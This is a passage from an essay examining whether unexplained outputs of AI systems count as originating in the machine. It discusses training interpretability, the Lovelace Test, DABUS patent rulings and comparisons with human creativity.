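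Muşat says researchers can explain finished algorithms better than they can explain how those algorithms emerge during training, and he calls closing this gap an open problem. In his view, measures like those of Nanda and colleagues show when the phases of training occur but not what drives them. He tried to explain what drives them in a very small network with his particle model. If two sums with different answers lie close together, the network has to fit a narrow boundary between them, which creates a steep gradient that pushes them apart. This explains the repulsion between his particles, but he says that fully understanding where even these forces come from requires further work.

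Training is also harder to explain than a finished network for practical reasons. A finished network is a single set of weights, while a long training run passes through hundreds of thousands of sets, each dependent on all the earlier ones. Researchers can test an idea about a finished circuit in seconds by switching off a few features, but they usually have to train the network again to test an idea about training.

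### Right answers from disordered weights

If training is so hard to follow, the network it produces might reach correct answers in a disorganized way. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley argue that SGD tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one idea in several disconnected places, and entangled if it mixes ideas that should be separate.

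Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and gives its colour as output. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing ones they liked and letting the program randomly change the networks behind them. The researchers used SGD to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

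The networks produced nearly identical outputs but had very different internal structures. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made an eye wink. The network seemed to contain the parts of a face. In the networks trained with SGD, changing a weight usually distorted the whole picture in ways unrelated to a skull's structure. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the same disorder in large models may harm generalisation, creativity and the ability to keep learning.

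Budd and Scarfe say this paper was the breakthrough in their thinking about creativity. They think it shows that how a representation develops matters, as well as what it represents. If they are right, the claim about training needs an important qualification, because training might create a method that works on the test cases but is a poor basis for anything further.

The comparison has two weaknesses, however. The SGD networks learned one fixed picture, so nothing in their training favoured a mouth that could open, while the Picbreeder skull came from a long line of ancestors that people had selected for being interesting. The tidier result may therefore come from that varied history rather than from avoiding gradient descent. Single weights and units can also look muddled even when combinations of them are readable. Most units in Haiku respond to several unrelated things, but Lindsey and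 colleagues still found readable features spread across them.

Language models show signs of both order and disorder. Haiku's two methods of addition and its separate account of how it adds look fractured. But it uses the same feature for 6 plus 9 in sums, tables and citations. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the parts of the graphs that seemed shared between languages, 20 were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. Haiku also shared more features between languages than a smaller model did, the opposite of what we would expect if disorder simply grew with size.

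## Does an unexplained result originate in the machine?

Nobody can yet explain most of what a large language model writes. The training claim includes this as a premise, and some people treat it as close to proof of the claim. They reason that if even a system's builders can't explain how it produced something, the system itself must be the source.

### The Lovelace Test

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) built a formal test on this idea in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*. Turing had proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in conversation, but they objected that this encourages programmers to trick people. Their test concerns what a system's designer can account for. They named it after Lovelace, who in their view held that only computers that originate things should count as having minds.

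Arnaudov (2007), in *Faults in Turing Test and Lovelace Test. Introduction of Educational Test*, quotes the conditions from a version of the paper dated 2000. An artificial agent A, designed by a person H, passes if and only if:

1. A produces an output, o.
2. The output does not come from a fluke hardware error but from processes that A can repeat.
3. Nobody who knows what H knows and has the same means, including H, can use A's architecture, knowledge base and core functions to explain how A arrived at o.

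In the paper's example, a man called Jones builds a story-writing program, switches it on, and gets a stunning story. If Jones can't explain how the program wrote it, and has no reason to suspect a fluke, the program should count as genuinely creative, "at least provisionally". The test's three conditions don't mention quality or novelty, although R&D World's summary says the result must be valuable, novel and surprising.

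The second condition excludes flukes, such as a failing memory chip that happens to turn a dull sentence into a good one. In the Jones example, the program meets this condition if it can write other stories as good as the first. Because the condition doesn't require the same output twice, a chatbot that picks its words at random can meet it, and so can a model that proves a theorem in only one of three attempts.

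The third condition matters most. A simpler version requires only that H cannot explain how A produced o. The longer wording presumably excludes explanations such as "I asked for a sad story", which don't describe what happened inside the program.

### A puppet with a knowledge base

One might expect a learning machine to pass easily, since Turing had predicted that its teacher would be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. But Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci thought they could easily answer Turing, and they called his learning machine a puppet. In the passage that Arnaudov quotes, their argument about neural networks has four steps:

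1. A trained network computes some function.
2. A formal system can represent that function, and one can think of this system as a knowledge base.
3. Suppose a computer scientist is in command of the knowledge base and of the deductions that follow from it.
4. That scientist has the same reasons to call the network a puppet as the designers of Brutus, a story-writing program, have to admit that it "originates nothing".

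This argument states the storage claim in logical terms, and its first two steps are sound. The list of weights, together with the rules for multiplying and adding them, is a knowledge base from which every output follows. The third step is weak because nobody wrote the weights of a trained network the way the designers of Brutus wrote its knowledge base, and nobody is in command of those weights in any useful sense.

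The argument about networks also replaces the test's standard, which is what the actual designer or someone equally well informed can explain, with what an imaginary scientist could deduce. Every ordinary program fails by the scientist's standard, because its outputs always follow from its code and inputs. Nearly every large language model passes by the designer's standard, because its makers can't explain most of what it writes.

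The three researchers would not welcome that second result, because they suspected that no information-processing machine could ever pass. They thought Lovelace may have wanted an autonomy "beyond the bounds of ordinary causation and mathematics". They even ruled out oracle machines, imaginary computers that can answer questions no real computer could. They intended a test that machines would probably always fail, but today's networks meet its literal conditions every day.

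Whether a network meets the third condition depends on what counts as an explanation. Anyone with the weights can repeat every multiplication behind an answer, and if that counts, no network meets the condition. But if a person has to be able to follow the explanation, any system meets it once it is large and messy enough. Arnaudov makes this objection when he says that the condition is easy to meet by making the system hopelessly complex and unable to analyse itself, or by letting chance influence its decisions.

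In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks tries to keep the standard high by separating surprising results from inexplicable ones. He writes that programs often produce results nobody anticipated, but the question is whether the programmer still can't explain them in hindsight. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. AlphaGo's makers could explain move 37 by saying that they had trained the program to win and that its search had rated this move highest. That explains why AlphaGo tends to play good moves, but not what was good about this one, which is what a Go player would want to know.

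### When an explanation arrives

Suppose someone had applied the test to the network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113. It would have met the first two conditions, because it answered 42 to 57 + 98 every time. It would also have met the third before the researchers analyzed it, because they couldn't yet explain its answers. Once they had found the circles and the trigonometric identities, it would have failed, even though none of its weights had changed.

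The word "provisionally" allows for such reversals, but it could mean two things. The lack of an explanation might be evidence of origination, which a later explanation can overturn. Origination must then be something more than being unexplained, and the test leaves that undefined. Or origination might just mean being unexplained, in which case a program's creativity would depend on its designer's memory. If a programmer wrote a story generator, then lost the code and forgot how it worked, the program might start to pass the test.

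Under the Lovelace Test, a result that can be explained does not count as originating in the machine. Yet explaining the addition network strengthened the case that something had originated there. Before anyone understood the network, it might have been using any number of shortcuts. The explanation gave the strongest evidence that training had produced a method which no example stated. If anything in the network did originate in training, we know about it only through this explanation, which also makes the network fail the test.

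Unexplained outputs can also be dull. Claude 3.5 Haiku picked 1945 as the year the Second World War ended, and its makers couldn't trace how it had recognised the right answer. Because the model could repeat the result, it met the test's literal definition of creativity.

If nobody can explain an output, it probably didn't come from anything the designers deliberately wrote into the system. It could still have come from the training examples, the user's request, the random choices or the training process, so it is too early to credit the machine. For example, GPT-5 seemed to have solved ten Erdős problems, but the solutions came from published papers, though no programmer had supplied them.

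According to R&D World, the computer scientist Mark Riedl complained that the original test had no clear or measurable parameters. In his replacement, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator sets constraints and checks whether the output meets them, without judging whether it is surprising. The evaluator might ask for a story with a lighthouse, a forged letter and no dialogue. This test is much easier to apply, but a network that had memorised a suitable story would pass.

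### Four words that people confuse

People who argue from mystery to originality often use "random", "unpredictable" and "unexplained" as if they meant the same thing. They describe different properties, and so does "irreproducible":

- A process is random if its starting conditions leave more than one outcome open. The decay of a radioactive atom is the standard example.
- A result is unpredictable if nobody can work out what it will be before it happens, like the throw of a die.
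- A result is irreproducible if repeating the procedure does not bring it back. When Summers and Dinneen repeated a training run with every random choice fixed, rounding on parallel hardware still produced networks that disagreed on about one image in ten.
- A result is unexplained if nobody can say why it came about rather than some other result. Haiku's choice of 1945 is unexplained in this sense.

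Each property can occur without the others.

| Case | Random? | Can anyone predict it? | Can anyone reproduce it? | Can anyone explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay of one radioactive atom | Yes | No | No | Only its probability |
| Throw of a die | For practical purposes | No | No | Yes, by mechanics |
| Digit of π that nobody has calculated | No | Only by calculating it | Yes | Yes |
| Training run with a fixed seed on parallel chips | For practical purposes | Overall accuracy, roughly | Not exactly | Why runs differ, yes |
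| Language model's answer when it always takes the most probable word | No | Only by running the model | Yes, apart from rounding | Mostly not |

Random processes can have predictable results. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will be within 1,000 of 500,000 about 95% of the time.

None of these properties makes a result creative, and creative work doesn't need any of them. The roll of a die is unpredictable but not creative. If a mathematician kept a diary of every false start and borrowed trick that led to her proof, other people could explain how she found it, and anyone could check it by repeating her steps, but she would still have originated it. The argument that a machine originated a result because nobody can explain it fails, since a lack of explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for originality.

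### An inventor called DABUS

Patent law requires an answer to the question of origin, because the right to a patent belongs first to the inventor. Stephen Thaler, who had patented the "creativity machine" with the disturbed network, named a later system, DABUS, as the inventor in two European patent applications. If DABUS was the inventor, it was unclear who, if anyone, could own the patents.

Others shared credit with a computer before him. In their article on patent law, Kim and colleagues mention the mathematician Doron Zeilberger, who often lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Some have described Ekhad as Zeilberger's pseudonym. Kim and colleagues also cite a study which found that describing AI in human terms can change how people allocate credit for artworks made with it. The name on a paper or patent application is therefore poor evidence of where the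 work came from.

Some lawyers have drawn radical conclusions. Yanisky-Ravid and Liu argued in 2018 that looking for the human inventor behind a patent is no longer relevant, and Dornis wrote in 2020 that the end of patent law was near. Other proposals would recognise AI as an inventor, or judge whether an invention is obvious by whether it would be obvious to a skilled machine rather than a skilled person. Kim and colleagues think nearly everyone could agree that patent law would need rethinking if computers really invented things on their own, but people disagree about whether they do.

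One premise behind such proposals is that machine learning systems are autonomous, non-deterministic and unpredictable. Proponents argue that if the same input can produce different results that nobody foresaw, nothing connects a person's input to the output, so no person invented it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that machine learning is much less revolutionary for patent law than people often suppose. They warn that accounts of the technology can give the impression that a computer needs only a goal to produce an invention. In practice, people also choose the data and the method of search. Randomness doesn't break the link between these choices and the result, because most of it comes from a seed, and anyone with the program, the data and the seed can repeat the search (apart from rounding differences).

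This is a good answer to the claim that chance cuts the link between person and result. But it doesn't show that the person invented the result, because being able to repeat a search is different from knowing what it will find. A program could look for a good antenna by varying 20 measurements, each with ten possible values. That gives 10²⁰ designs, though the objective may fit on one line. An engineer who writes that line and chooses the seed still doesn't know which design will win until the program stops.

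A person could in principle do the same sums, but that doesn't help the argument. Producing one token with a model of 8 billion weights requires about 16 billion multiplications and additions, or about 500 years of work at one per second without sleep. The person would learn the answer only at the end, and to say that she had it all along is to make the assumption Turing rejected.

Unforeseen results don't make the machine the inventor, because people also invent things they did not foresee. In 1856 the 18-year-old chemist William Perkin tried to make quinine and got a purple sludge instead. He noticed that it dyed silk, and he patented the dye, mauve. He couldn't have explained it, since chemists settled its structure only in 1994. Perkin gets the credit, rather than his equipment, because he recognised what he had found and worked out how to use it.

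Patent law has long accepted that a person can invent something without understanding why it works. The US Supreme Court held this in a 1911 case about rubber tyres. American courts do require conception, the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea" of the complete invention. When an AI system is involved, the question is therefore who first had a clear idea of the thing that works. If an engineer asks a model for a better valve and the model describes one in full, her choice of goal doesn't show that she conceived the valve, and neither does the fact that the same random seed would reproduce the output.

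### What the courts decided

The courts have mostly avoided this problem by ruling on what the word "inventor" means. The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, decided that an AI system cannot be an inventor under the Patent Act, according to *Developments in the Patentability of AI Inventions and AI-Assisted Inventions*, a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. In November 2025 the US patent office replaced its 2024 guidance. Under the new guidance, AI systems are tools that may play a significant part in inventing, but only people can be inventors.

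An Australian judge accepted in July 2021 that DABUS could be an inventor, but an appeal court overturned his decision the following year. The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's applications in December 2023.

These decisions settle who may be named as an inventor on a patent application, but not whether DABUS originated anything. The British court said it was not deciding whether advances made by autonomous machines should be patentable. The rules also affect what applicants are likely to say. Thaler wanted to establish that his machine had invented something, so he had a reason to play down his own part. A company that wants a valid patent has good reason to play down the machine's part, and Quinn Emanuel now advises applicants to document the human contribution carefully. Future patent filings will therefore be weak evidence of how much AI systems contribute.

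### People can't explain their ideas either

If being unexplained were enough for origination, people would easily qualify as originators, because hardly anyone can say where a good idea came from. Sæbø and Brovold (2024), in *On the stochastics of human and artificial creativity*, note that brain imaging has identified some of the regions and networks involved in creativity, but that researchers still don't fully understand it, especially the sudden "eureka" moment.

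Arnaudov objects to the Lovelace Test. He grants that a designer who could detect everything a machine perceived, and emulate its mind exactly, would see that its construction and perceptions determined everything it did. But he asks why we think people are any different, when they have forgotten or can't trace the inputs that led to their decisions. He concludes that human creators don't really create anything new either.

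One can accept his comparison without accepting that conclusion. Suppose neuroscientists traced every step by which a composer arrived at a melody. Most people would still credit her with writing it. If explaining a human idea doesn't take credit away from the person, then explaining a network's output shouldn't automatically take credit away from the network, and failing to explain the output shouldn't give the network credit.

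Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci mention the doctrine of agent causation, which would give them a way to treat people and machines differently. It holds that people make decisions directly, with no ordinary physical chain of causes behind them. If that is true, human originality differs from anything a computer does, but the distinction then depends mostly on a disputed theory of free will. A designer's inability to explain an output would be no evidence that a machine had this power, since every machine has an ordinary chain of causes, whether or not anyone can follow it.

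### Intention, judgement and responsibility

Intention is one way to separate people from machines that doesn't depend on a result being unexplained. A novelist sets out to write a novel, while a language model writes one because somebody asked. Most human work differs from most machine work in this way, but intention and origination don't always occur together. Perkin did not intend to make a dye, and a painter who works on commission hasn't chosen the subject.

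Judgement is a better candidate, and it is central to Sæbø and Brovold's account. They start from the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer school, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The proposal conjectured that creative thinking differs from merely competent thinking by "the injection of some randomness", which intuition must guide. But they warn that people often mistake randomness for creativity, when a new idea also has to work.

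They compare thinking to the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard method in statistics. It alternates between proposing a random change and deciding whether to keep it. In its simplest form, the rule is

chance of keeping the new idea = score of the new idea / score of the old one (or 1, if the new idea scores higher)

If the current idea scores 4 and the new one scores 8, the algorithm always moves to the new one. If the new one scores 1, the algorithm moves to it a quarter of the time, which stops the algorithm from getting stuck on the first decent idea. On this account, the proposals can be random without making the whole process random, because which ideas last depends on their scores.

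Sæbø and Brovold call this "thinking inside the box", since the scores always come from the same standard. Thinking outside the box means changing the standard, so that a person comes to value ideas that previously seemed worthless, much as Kekulé had to stop regarding closed chains of carbon as impossible. Sæbø and Brovold conclude that the systems of early 2024 could not act creatively on their own at a human level.

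Research can test this comparison because it concerns what a system does, and later evidence has shifted it somewhat. Reasoning models now propose ideas, check them and abandon them without a person's help. In Epoch AI's mathematical tests, a separate program judged the finished proof, but GPT-6 Astra had to decide which approaches were worth pursuing for hours at a time. There is much less evidence that models can revise the standards they judge by. The models in the OMEGA experiments mostly failed on problems that required a new approach, although they were far weaker than Astra.

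Responsibility separates people from machines more sharply. An author can defend a claim, correct it, or suffer for making it up, whereas a model has nothing at stake. OpenAI, not its model, had to withdraw the three faulty mathematics manuscripts. This is a good reason for journals and courts to insist on a human name. But whoever must answer for a result may not be its source, just as a publisher can withdraw a faulty book it didn't write.
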